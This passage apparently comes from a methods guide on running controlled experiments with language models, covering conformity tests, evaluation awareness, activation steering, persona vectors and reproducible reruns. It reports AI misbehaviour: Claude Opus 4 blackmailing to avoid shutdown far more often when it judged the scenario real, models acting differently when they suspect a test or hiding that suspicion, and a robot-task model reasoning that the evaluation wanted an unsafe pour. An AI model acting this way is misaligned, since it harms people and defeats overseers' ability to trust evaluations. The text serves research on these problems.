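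In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people say which line matches another in length after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. They repeat the actors' answer a little over a third of the time. Bose wrote the actors' answers into the prompt. He also invented an equivalent experiment that used strings of symbols instead of lines. The table shows how often gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, gave the group's wrong answer.

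| | Lines | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment not named | 0% | 0% |
| Experiment named | 83.3% | 39.2% |

When the model conformed, it sometimes stated the correct answer before following the group, so it had not misjudged the lines. A researcher who used only the version that named the experiment would have concluded that the model was highly conformist. But naming a conformity experiment could have suggested to the model that it should conform. Bose acknowledges this and proposes giving the model the wrong name for an experiment, but hasn't yet run this test.

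Naming the experiment barely affected two Llama models unless the prompt also described the participant as cooperative and fond of group harmony. With that description, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines and 3.8% of trials with symbols, which suggests that it was reproducing what it had learned about Asch's experiment.

Disguising a task can also change more than its familiarity. In Bose's version of the anchoring experiment, the prompt mentions a number before asking for an estimate. The number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates of real quantities it knew, but when the quantities were invented, the model more or less repeated the number. Bose points out that this was reasonable because the number was the only information the model had, so the result isn't necessarily a strong bias that appears when the model can't rely on memory. Inventing the quantities had removed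 the model's knowledge of the subject as well as its familiarity with the experiment.

Bose's paper is a single-author preprint, and only its conformity experiment used more than one model. In that experiment, even the textbook lines produced no conformity when the prompt didn't name the experiment, which suggests that familiarity isn't always a problem. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 well-known studies for models to take part in and also tried paraphrased and anonymized versions. They found that a model could recognize a study without reproducing its result, or the other way around, so asking a model whether it recognizes an experiment is a poor substitute for running a disguised version.

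Models often answer differently when given an unfamiliar version of a situation. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) tested models on the trolley problem, a standard moral dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley, and on an equivalent story about a trolley in the skies. It also asked whether diverting the trolley was permissible and whether the model would do it. Only two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, were consistent across all the versions. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) report that models also differ greatly from one another on new items. They recommend checking a model against human answers for every new use.

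### Suspecting a test

A model that doesn't recognize a particular experiment may still suspect that it is a test. How often this happens depends on the model and on how researchers look for it. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes tasks with simulated robots, examined the visible reasoning of models given hazardous tasks. The reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes in which the model kept acting and seeing the results. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no sign of suspicion, and OpenAI's models showed their reasoning too rarely to judge.

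*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models extremely rarely mentioned a possible test in its own tasks. It treats this rate as a lower bound on how often they recognized one, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers have trained a model to add a certain kind of annotation to its code only when being evaluated, and have found cases where it did so without mentioning an evaluation. The same paper cites evidence that frontier models, when asked, can distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance. Counting spontaneous remarks may therefore miss much of what a model can detect.

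DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests, and the model might refuse those anyway. In one episode with a robot, a model noted that refusing might be the "correct" behavior in a simulated test, but decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured the liquid.

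Experiments that change the model's apparent belief are better evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes several. In one, researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. This changed the models' behavior, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. In another, adding or removing remarks about a test in models' reasoning changed how often they took covert actions. Anthropic suppressed such remarks in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by altering its internal activity, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that in some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave. Suspicion of a test can evidently affect a model's behavior, but researchers can't assume that it always improves that behavior.

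### When the model itself decides that the scenario is real

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, which introduced the blackmail scenario, compared versions of it. In one version, the researchers added a notice telling Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and that it should first work out which. They ran this version 500 times.

| What Claude Opus 4 concluded | Share of runs | Blackmail |
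|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not reported |

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more than eight times as often when it concluded that the situation was real, but this doesn't show that the conclusion caused the blackmail. Anthropic didn't assign the conclusions. The model reached them after writing out its thoughts, which differed between runs, and whatever led it to conclude that the situation was real may also have led it to blackmail.

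The invented figures below show how this could happen. The model's reasoning focuses on either the threat to shut it down or how contrived the emails seem. Its stated conclusion has no effect on what it does next.

| What the model thinks about | Runs concluding "real" | Runs concluding "evaluation" | Blackmail, whatever it concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat | 90 | 20 | 60% |
| The contrived emails | 10 | 300 | 3% |

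The blackmail rate is 54% (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 3%) among the 100 runs that conclude the situation is real, and 6.6% among the 320 that conclude it is an evaluation. These rates are almost exactly the same as Anthropic's, even though changing the conclusion would not affect the blackmail rate.

The invoice assistant's yes-or-no answer was different, because only the sampler's draw decided it. A researcher could run a similar experiment here by stopping each run just before the conclusion, making one copy that concludes "real" and another that concludes "evaluation", and letting both continue. Both copies would contain the same earlier thoughts, so these could not explain a difference in blackmail rates. The best runs to use are those in which the model might have reached either conclusion. If its thoughts have pointed to a test for ten sentences, a sudden conclusion that the situation is real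 would be off-policy, and the model might reverse it.

Anthropic did assign the notice asking the model to consider whether it was in a test, so the notice's effect is easier to interpret. About 80 of the runs with a stated conclusion ended in blackmail. Even if every run without a conclusion had also ended in blackmail, the overall rate with the notice would be at most 30%. Without the notice, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% or 96% of runs, depending on whether the scenario also gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's. The notice therefore made blackmail much less likely.

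The notice probably reduced blackmail in some way besides making the model conclude that it was in a test. Even when the model saw the notice and concluded that the situation was real, it blackmailed less often (55.1%) than it did without the notice. Thinking about tests at all may have made it more cautious, or the notice may have prompted it to deliberate longer.

Anthropic suggests models may normally believe the scenario is real, and tests may therefore underestimate how often they would misbehave in real use. It also warns that a model's stated conclusion may not match what it believes, so none of this is certain. Claude Opus 4 is also an old model now, and Anthropic has since run other simulations on newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

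### Checking what an edit changed

Several checks can show whether an edit did what the researcher intended. Suppose the assistant with the incorrect invoice tells the customer about a $20 overcharge in 80% of 400 runs, and about a $2,000 overcharge in 68% of another 400. The 95% margin of error on this 12-point drop is about 6 points either way, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it. But it isn't yet clear that the size of the overcharge caused the drop.

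The researcher should make the same change in several ways. For example, other pairs of versions could use $35 and $3,500, write the sums in words, or mention the overcharge in an email instead of a table. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, recommends varying the task and its wording and using items that a model can't have seen in training. If the drop appears in only one pair, it probably depends on something specific to that pair.

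Irrelevant edits show how much the reporting rate moves when nothing important has changed. The researcher could make 20 of them, such as changing the invoice number or the date, and run each 400 times. If the size of the overcharge mattered no more than an invoice number, its effect would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 21 effects. Suppose changing the overcharge moves the rate by 12 points, and three of the irrelevant edits move it at least as much. The overcharge effect would rank that high by chance about 19% of the time (4/21), so this is weak evidence that the size matters. If none of the irrelevant edits move the rate that much, the figure is 4.8% (1/21). Five irrelevant edits would be too few, because the figure could never fall below 1/6.

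Edits meant to be irrelevant must not convey relevant information, but names often do. Dafoe and colleagues repeated an experiment on whether Americans are less willing to support welfare for an applicant called Latoya than for one called Emily. The name changed what respondents assumed about the applicant's past and future. Stating how good a worker she was removed most of these differences, but respondents still made different assumptions about how poor her family had been and whether she would soon have another child. The names on the résumés in Macar and colleagues' hiring experiment may have conveyed similar information.

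Neither check detects an inference that the model makes under every wording. A $2,000 overcharge suggests a bigger customer than a $20 overcharge does, however the prompt is worded, and the model may infer that a big company would find the mistake itself. To detect such an inference, the researcher has to ask the model about it, for example by asking how many employees the customer has.

A good question of this kind is about something that the edit might suggest and that could affect the model's decision, but that the edited detail wouldn't cause in reality. The customer's size meets all three conditions. The customer's anger fails the third, because a larger overcharge does make people angrier. If the model reports fewer large overcharges because it predicts an angrier customer, that is part of the effect of the amount, not a confound.

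Dafoe and colleagues had to put these questions in the same survey as the question about a military strike. With a model, the researcher can ask them in separate copies that start from the same context, so the questions can't affect the decision. Using separate copies matters most when asking whether the model suspects a test, since Anthropic's notice changed behavior so much when it was part of the run. But a model that estimates the number of employees when asked may not have considered that number when making its decision, so a difference in these answers suggests a confound but doesn't prove one.

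If the copies give different answers about the customer's size, the researcher can state the size in both versions, though this may make it seem important. Or the story could say that a software fault added a random amount to every customer's invoice. The model could then infer nothing about the customer from the amount, and the researcher could ask the same questions again to check whether this had worked.

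## Setting an attitude directly and observing behavior

People who like exercise tend to exercise more. Their attitude may cause the behavior, or there may be another explanation, such as exercise making people like it. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.30 between attitudes and later behavior across 426 studies. In the 239 studies that accounted for past behavior, it was 0.14. Even the smaller correlation can't show that attitudes cause behavior, because something else, such as a new friend who exercises, could change both.

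### What else persuasion changes

To test whether intentions cause behavior, psychologists try to change people's intentions and then observe what they do. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36, and that rise in behavior is enough to increase the share of people who do something from 50% to about 66%. Conner and Norman describe a review of 87 treatments that changed attitudes, which found effects of 0.47 on attitudes and 0.38 on behavior. A review of 11 experiments on physical activity found effects of 0.45 on intentions but only 0.15 on behavior.

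Persuasion changes more than attitudes and intentions. A leaflet about heart disease may make people intend to exercise, but it also gives them information, shows them what the researchers hope to hear, and may frighten them. Any of these could change what people do, or what they say they did, without first changing their intentions.

According to Conner and Norman, Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments in which the treatment hardly changed intentions (0.07) but behavior still changed by 0.20. If the 47 successful treatments also changed behavior by 0.20 through other routes, stronger intentions would account for only 0.16 of their 0.36 effect on behavior. This is a rough estimate, because the two groups of experiments used different treatments. Treatments that changed intentions more tended to change behavior more (r = 0.57), so intentions probably have some effect, but persuasion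 can't isolate that effect.

### How activation steering works

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, its internal state at that token is a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model is running. To study generosity, for example, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Write two sets of prompts that ask the same questions but tell the model to answer either generously or selfishly.
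2. Record the activations at one layer and average them within each set.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, v = h₊ − h₋, where h₊ is the generous average and h₋ the selfish one. Anything the two sets have in common, such as the topics of the questions, cancels out.
4. Run the model on a new text that doesn't mention generosity, and replace the activations h at that layer with h + cv. The number c sets the strength, and a negative c pushes toward selfishness.
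5. With the same v and c, ask the model about its attitude in some runs and give it a chance to act in others.

This is an edited rerun that keeps the context word for word. Unlike an edit to a model's written reasoning, steering doesn't add a sentence that the model could read and react to. The separate runs in the last step also prevent the model from matching its behavior to an answer it has just given.

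### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used this method to find directions for character traits, including evil and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), which they called persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues explain in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) that a second model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only replies that score high enough on both go into the averages. Researchers have used the vectors to steer models, monitor how further training changes them, and filter out unsafe training data.

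Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B at different stages of training. Vectors formed within the first 0.22% of training, and these early vectors still steered the finished chatbot. The model had no assistant character at that stage, so the researchers used descriptions of a person named Alex instead of instructions to the model. A vector that makes a chatbot give cruel answers may therefore represent cruelty in characters generally rather than the chatbot's own attitude.

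In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested whether persona vectors also change decisions. They steered Qwen 2.5-7B toward altruism and had it divide $100 between itself and another player. It gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. But steering toward forgiveness had opposite effects on the model's words and choices in several games. In one, where the other player had betrayed its trust, the strongly steered model talked about rebuilding confidence, which a second model rated as very forgiving, but it sent the other player less money than before.

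Sun and Zhang asked for the decision and a justification in the same reply, so each could influence the other. Their experiment can't show whether the direction affected the decision and the justification separately.

### Statements and risks in separate runs

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, measured self-reports and behavior in separate runs of four models with public weights. They measured self-reports with a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks, and behavior with two tasks from research on people. In the card task, the model is given the number of loss cards among 32 face-down cards and responds with how many it would turn over. Most cards add points, but a loss card brings a penalty and ends the round. In the balloon task, each pump earns money until the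 balloon bursts.

The directions came from four kinds of material: descriptions of people who take risks, broad personality profiles that never mention risk, instructions about the task, and the model's own choices. The last kind came from comparing the model's activations on card boards where it would turn many cards with its activations on boards where it would turn few.

Kocielnik and colleagues added each direction at a positive and a negative strength, took the difference between the two results, and divided it by the standard deviation of the same difference for random directions. The table shows the median effects. The researchers counted an individual effect only if it was above about 3.5.

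| Source of the direction | Effect on self-report | Effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Personality profiles | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| Task instructions | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) | 6.2 |
| The model's own choices | 1.8 | 42.1 |

The directions in the first two rows made the models describe themselves as bigger risk-takers in 31 of 40 tests, but didn't clearly change their behavior in any of 40 tests. Raising the strength to eight times the usual level didn't clearly change it either. Studies that compare models' stated values with their choices often find a mismatch too, but they usually use different prompts for the question and the choice, which could explain the mismatch. Here the same internal change affected how the models described themselves without clearly changing their bets.

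Self-reports seem fairly easy to change by steering. In *Don't Ask* (2026), steering along the direction for a concept such as wellbeing changed models' numerical self-ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. A changed self-report is therefore poor evidence of a changed attitude, if an attitude is supposed to affect behavior as well.

The task instructions most closely match the experiments that Webb and Sheeran reviewed, because some of the instructions state an intention to follow a "gain-seeking strategy" in the card task. They were also the only kind of material that affected both self-reports and behavior. But another instruction was "Flip as many cards as possible", so the direction might simply make the model give larger numbers.

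To test how much of the steering direction's effect on behavior depended on superficial cues, such as large quantities and the wording of the task, Kocielnik and colleagues found twelve directions for such cues and removed them from the steering direction v. Removing a cue direction u of length 1 gives v − (v·u)u, which is v without the part that points along u. After the removal, 32% of the effect on behavior remained (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%), too little to distinguish from the effects of random directions.

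### Bold models or safe boards

The effect for the models' own choices is 42.1, but the unit is small because random directions hardly change the bets. One direction raised the log-odds of turning over more than half the cards by 0.85, which would raise a probability of 40% to 61%. That is still a substantial change, and 74% of the effect on behavior remained after the researchers removed the superficial cues.

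It is less clear that the direction represents an attitude to risk. When Kocielnik and colleagues applied a direction from one task to the other, only about 7% of the effect carried over. A direction that increased risk-taking in general should have made the model turn over more cards and pump the balloon more.

Adding the direction may instead have changed the model's estimate of the board's risk. A model probably turns more cards when there are few loss cards, so comparing its high and low choices also compares safe boards with dangerous ones. Adding the direction could therefore make a dangerous board seem safer, much as the word "democracy" makes survey respondents picture a different country. The twelve cues don't obviously rule this out. One could check by asking the steered model, in separate runs, how many loss cards are on the board.

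The measure of behavior is also limited because the models were still answering a question, stating in advance how many cards they would turn or how often they would pump. In the balloon task, a plain number was rarely the model's most likely reply, so the scores there depend on about 4% of the probability.

Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a direction that changed behavior with the reverse of one that changed self-reports. In 77% of these cases, self-reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions, so steering can make a model sound more cautious while it takes bigger risks. They conclude that agreement between a model's statements and its behavior is weak evidence that one disposition produces both.

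People show a similar gap. In a large study that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, questionnaires about risk agreed with one another, but behavioral tasks correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other. The tasks may be part of the reason, since a person's choices about cards may not reveal much about the risks they take with money or on ski slopes.

### Copies trained on different reactions

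A researcher can also set an attitude by training it into a model. The researcher makes several copies of one model and trains each copy further on its own set of texts, with the sets differing in only one respect. Human studies have no equivalent, because even identical twins grow up with different friends and experiences.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, made six copies of each of ten models and trained each copy on about 343 first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions expressed one of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. GPT-4o wrote all the reactions in reply to questions like "What went through your mind?" The events and questions were the same for every copy, and the replies rarely named the belief.

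The copies then took a questionnaire that clinicians had written, with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. Wu and colleagues focused on questions that the training hadn't covered, such as how the respondent copes with problems or explains events. On average, a copy chose the reply matching its trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than the original model did, depending on the model. The original models' average was 16.7%, or one in six.

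The training also changed behavior on other tasks. Wu and colleagues added the option "I don't know" to multiple-choice factual questions. Copies trained to believe they were incapable gave this option 7 to 16 points more probability than copies trained to believe they were capable. On questions that both copies answered correctly without the option, the incapable copies were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to say they didn't know. The two kinds of copy got about the same number right without the option, so the difference probably isn't due to knowledge. Simple imitation is also unlikely, because only 4 of the 343 training replies for the incapable belief contained the phrase "I don't know".

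Copies trained to believe they were worthless were also 7 to 15 points less likely to state a need of their own than copies trained to believe they were worthy. Wu and colleagues had predicted both effects, but some of their other predictions failed. Believing they were unlovable or lovable had no clear effect of its own on the copies' behavior, and copies with positive beliefs accepted unfavorable deals more often, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

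For three models, Wu and colleagues also trained a copy on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. These neutral copies chose the "worthy" replies 14 to 24 points more often than the original models did. The copies trained on the worthy belief exceeded the neutral ones by only 5 to 17 points. Such studies need this control because a researcher who compared the belief-trained copies only with the original models would attribute the whole increase to the belief.

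A single difference in training can still produce many differences between the copies. The incapable copies might have learned a hesitant way of speaking that affects both the questionnaire and the factual questions, without any belief connecting the two. Wu and colleagues took a step toward testing this in Llama-3.1-8B by removing the part of the training's effect on the weights that was specific to one belief. Among replies of the same kind (positive or negative) as the trained belief, the share expressing that belief fell from 51.1% to 44.8%. Removing the part specific to another belief had little effect. They report this result for the questionnaire, so running the "I don't know" task after the same removal would show whether the behavior depends on the same change.

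Another result suggests that the copies learned something simpler than a belief about themselves. Wu and colleagues measured how likely each reply was after the uninformative prompt "Say something" and subtracted this from its score on the questionnaire. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the increase in matching replies from around 22 points to 6.1, and the increase was no longer specific to the trained belief. Training had therefore mostly made the model more likely to give certain replies whatever the situation. The copies also didn't express their beliefs more strongly in relevant situations, whereas a person who feels incapable would presumably feel it most before an exam.

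### Learning what one believes from what one does

Wu and colleagues base their predictions on Aaron Beck's theory that a person's core belief about themselves produces their immediate reactions. Their training worked in the opposite direction, from reactions to belief. Bem's self-perception theory similarly holds that people infer what they like partly from what they do.

Bem proposed self-perception theory in 1965, according to EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*. In a 1972 account quoted in Psychology Fanatic's *Self-Perception Theory*, he added that when internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable", people are in the same position as an outside observer. For example, a woman who isn't sure whether she likes jazz may notice that she keeps playing it and conclude that she likes it.

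Some of the results fit this theory. Before training, none of the six beliefs dominated the models' answers, which is roughly what we would expect if internal cues were weak. The reactions also increased matching replies more when they appeared as the model's own replies than when the same sentences appeared as the thoughts of someone called Sam (22.0 versus 16.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B).

Other results fit less well. Copies trained on their own replies changed their judgments of other people about as much as their judgments of themselves, whereas the woman in the example learns only that she herself likes jazz. Wu and colleagues also trained copies only on sentences from which the belief was hard to guess. The overall change was smaller, but the belief carried over to the untrained questions in about the same proportion as with more obvious sentences, even though an outside observer should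 learn less from vague ones.

The process also differs, because training adjusts the weights to make each reply more likely and does not require the model to look back at what it said and draw a conclusion. A simpler explanation is that the easiest way to make hundreds of such replies more likely is to make one type of character more likely, which also makes that character's other habits more likely.

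Steering could provide a more direct test of Bem's theory. Suppose a model would normally turn over 12 cards. A researcher steers it to choose 25, leaves this choice in the context, switches off the steering and asks how much the model likes taking risks. In other runs, the user tells the model to turn over 25 cards. If the model describes itself as a bigger risk-taker after choosing 25 than after being told to, that would match Bem's prediction that chosen acts affect attitudes more than ordered ones. Programs usually store some activations from earlier text, and these could carry the steering direction into the next answer, so the researcher would have to recompute them without steering.

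Kocielnik and colleagues couldn't observe this effect, because the models' own bets weren't in context when they answered the questionnaires. The small effect of own-choice directions on self-reports is therefore not evidence against Bem's theory.

### Checking what a direction does

A direction built for one trait may include others. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, and adding the nervousness direction also made the model somewhat more careless. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding one unit of the first also adds 0.6 units along the second. Researchers can subtract the overlap with the same formula that removes superficial cues, but only for traits they have thought to measure. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that persona vectors may also be partly entangled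 with a model's tendency to refuse requests.

Strong steering can also damage a model's general abilities. Sun and Zhang found that, at high strengths, the reasons Qwen gave no longer always matched its choices, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Steering it strongly away from altruism even made it offer more money in two games. A change in behavior at high strength may therefore result from this damage.

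The invented results below show how controls can reveal such problems. They come from adding a direction for honesty to the activations of the assistant that found a mistake in its invoice. Each percentage comes from 400 runs, with statements, acts and arithmetic tested separately.

| Direction and strength | Says it would report mistakes | Reports the mistake | Correct arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
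| None | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Honesty, 1 | 90% | 86% | 95% |
| Honesty, 2 | 97% | 91% | 94% |
| Honesty, 4 | 99% | 70% | 61% |
| Random, 2 | 81% | 79% | 94% |
| Random, 4 | 78% | 68% | 63% |

At strength 2, honest acts rise by 11 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. A random direction of the same strength has almost no effect, and the model's arithmetic stays good, so the honesty direction probably caused the increase. At strength 4, the model reports the mistake less often, but the random direction causes a similar drop, and both directions damage the model's arithmetic. A researcher who tested only strength 4 might conclude that the honesty direction makes the model praise honesty while acting less honestly.

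The comparison needs more than one random direction, because some have larger effects than others. Kocielnik and colleagues used eight per model. With so few, a 99% range extends 3.5 standard deviations either side of the average, compared with 2.6 with a very large number. The random directions also need to be applied at the same strength as the real one. At strength 8, Kocielnik and colleagues' random directions disturbed the questionnaire scores five to nine times as much as at strength 1.

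Moskvoretskii and colleagues used both random and shuffled controls. In a typical shuffled control, the researcher mixes up which replies came from which prompt before calculating the direction. The resulting direction still comes from real text but should no longer represent the trait. This makes it a stricter comparison than a random direction, which the model may hardly use.

Even if the honesty direction passes all these checks, it could represent something narrower than honesty, such as a habit of mentioning invoices. The researcher should therefore test it in other situations where honesty matters, such as admitting to a missed deadline, and in some where it doesn't, such as choosing a logo color. If the direction made the assistant more honest only about invoices, it would be like the directions that made models turn over more cards but hardly affected how often they pumped the balloon.

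## When the same prompt does not restore the same state

The same prompt can produce different texts even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the token with the highest score. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). They got 80 different texts, and the most common one came up 78 times.

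The first 102 tokens were the same in every text. They ended partway through a sentence about Feynman's birth, which 992 texts continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". This split produced only two versions, so the texts must have split many more times later.

Tiny arithmetic errors caused the 992-to-8 split, so it is not a response distribution. Such errors can reverse a choice only when two tokens have almost the same score, so at temperature 1 the model would probably produce the two continuations about equally often.

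### How other users' requests change the answer

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, does the same with the next 4, and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model adds up very long lists of numbers to calculate its scores. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the correct total was always zero.

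According to Thinking Machines Lab, generating text normally involves no additions that depend on which of a chip's processing units finishes first. The lab therefore rejects the common explanation that the texts vary because the units finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. When the researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results were identical to the last digit.

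The order changes because a server processes requests from several users together, in a batch. When the batch is large, each processing unit can add up a whole list. When the batch is small, some units would be idle, so the program may divide each list among several units and then combine their subtotals. The order of the additions therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. Nothing from their prompts enters the answer, but the scores can differ in their last digits. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. The chosen token becomes part of the context, so the rest of the text can change too.

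*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the number or version of graphics chips can also change the output. The problem is worst in models that write out their reasoning, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and answer.

Thinking Machines Lab solved the batch problem by making the program add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, after which all 1,000 texts were identical. This fix slows generation. With a smaller model, 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. An improved version took 42 seconds, 61.5% longer than the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a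 later implementation. That implementation also lets users set a random seed for each request, so they can repeat a run exactly at temperatures above zero.

Rounding hardly matters for estimating a response distribution, since a shift in probability from 70% to 70.1% is negligible. It matters more in studies that run each prompt once at temperature zero and treat the result as the model's only possible answer, and most when a researcher compares two texts word by word.

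### A changed model behind an unchanged name

Changes to a hosted model can have much larger effects than rounding. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) had models play a game in which giving up one credit gives a partner three. When the main model knew nothing about its partner, its rate of giving rose from roughly 60% to 93% within days, although the researchers kept requesting it by the same name.

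A rate near 60% based on 24 decisions, the usual number in these tests, has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points. With 24 decisions on each occasion, the margin on the 33-point rise would be about 22 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, although it becomes more plausible when a study measures many rates and picks out a striking change. The model name may also have started to refer to a different model. Wu and Xiao list the main model as Claude Sonnet 4.6 for tests on July 12 and Claude Sonnet 5 for tests from July 13, and they did not log the exact model behind the earliest answers. If one rate was measured before July 13 and the other on or after it, the rise is a difference between two models rather than a change in one.

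Some differences between conditions were more stable. A note saying that the current partner had kept its credit in an earlier round still reduced giving, while the same note about somebody else had no detectable effect. Wu and Xiao conclude that the direction of an effect is often more reproducible than the level of a response. The size of the effect may still change, however. If the note reduces giving to zero on both occasions, its effect grows from 60 to 93 percentage points because the starting rate is higher. The direction isn't always reproducible either, since one version of a model responded strongly to reports worded as percentages and another did not.

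A changing model is a serious problem when a researcher tests one condition on Monday and another on Friday. If the giving rate rises by 33 points between the two days, a friendly note tested only on Friday will appear to have made the model much more generous, even if the note had no effect. The researcher can avoid this by alternating the conditions, as Lehr and colleagues did in the Putin study. The researcher can also repeat an unrelated question throughout the study to see whether the model's answers to it shift.

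Downloading a model's weights keeps the model from changing, but its settings can still differ between runs. Wu and Xiao tested one DeepSeek model with its reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. With reasoning off, it gave all 24 times, with or without the note about its partner. With reasoning on, it gave 92% of the time without the note and never with it.

### Hidden text, memories and files

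In many chatbot applications, users see only part of the context. The company may add its own instructions, the date and a list of available tools, and change any of these without telling anyone. A memory feature may also add notes from earlier conversations. If a researcher asks about the United Nations 100 times with this feature on, the fortieth run may start with a note that the user keeps asking about the United Nations. The runs are then no longer independent, which is the problem Lazarsfeld's imaginary brainwashing was meant to solve. Researchers usually have more control over the context if they turn off the memory feature and use a programming interface.

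The software around a model can also do things the user didn't ask for. Wu and Xiao ran three of their six model configurations through the developers' own agent programs. For the main model, usage records showed that a smaller Claude model was also running. They checked that the answers came from the main model, and their main findings about the direction of effects held whether they used these programs or accessed the models directly.

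An agent, a model that can take actions such as editing files and sending emails, creates a further problem because its actions change the conditions in which the next run starts. Suppose the assistant that found a mistake in an invoice tells the customer, and the company's software marks the invoice as "customer notified". The researcher then clears the context and runs the assistant again. It opens the same invoice, reads the mark and does not report the mistake. The researcher might conclude that the assistant reports its mistakes inconsistently, even though the two runs started from different situations.

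To rerun an agent properly, the researcher has to restore its files, databases, inbox and clock along with its context. The easiest way is usually to run the agent in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and save a copy of the whole machine before each run. Restoring that copy doesn't reset the outside world, though, so websites may have changed and customers will still have read any emails they received during an earlier run.

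Researchers can record websites' responses during the original run and play them back in the rerun, but this works only while the agent requests the same pages. After an edit, the agent may open a page that nobody recorded. Using the live page would introduce differences that the edit didn't cause. A simulated website avoids this if every run, including the original, uses it, but a model may detect that the website is artificial and infer that it is being tested.

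When several agents interact, the researcher has to restore all of them, because each agent's messages become part of the others' contexts. Wu and Xiao made this easier by using ordinary code to pass messages between agents and having the models make only the decisions. In most of their tests, they avoided the problem by giving a model a written description of the situation and asking for one decision in a fresh session.

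### Replaying the draws of one run

Even if a researcher restores everything, new random draws can't show how one particular run would have gone under different conditions. Suppose a model refuses to tell a user how to open a lock, and the researcher wants to know whether it would still have refused in that run if the user had mentioned being a locksmith. The researcher can edit the prompt and run it again with the same random draws, which is called a same-noise rerun.

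Chatzi and colleagues use the Gumbel-max method, in which the sampler picks the token

T = argmaxₜ (ln Dₜ + Uₜ).

Dₜ is the probability that the network gives to token t, and argmax means the token with the highest total. Uₜ is random noise, drawn separately for each token from the Gumbel distribution, for which P(U ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)). A computer can produce this noise by drawing a random number V between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln V).

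Suppose the model's answer can begin with only one of three words. "Sorry" leads to a refusal, "Sure" to instructions, and "Why" to a question about what the user wants to do. The table shows one run before and after the edit.

| First word | Noise | Probability before | Total before | Probability after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.21 | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
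| "Why" | −0.40 | 0.10 | −2.70 | 0.10 | −2.70 |

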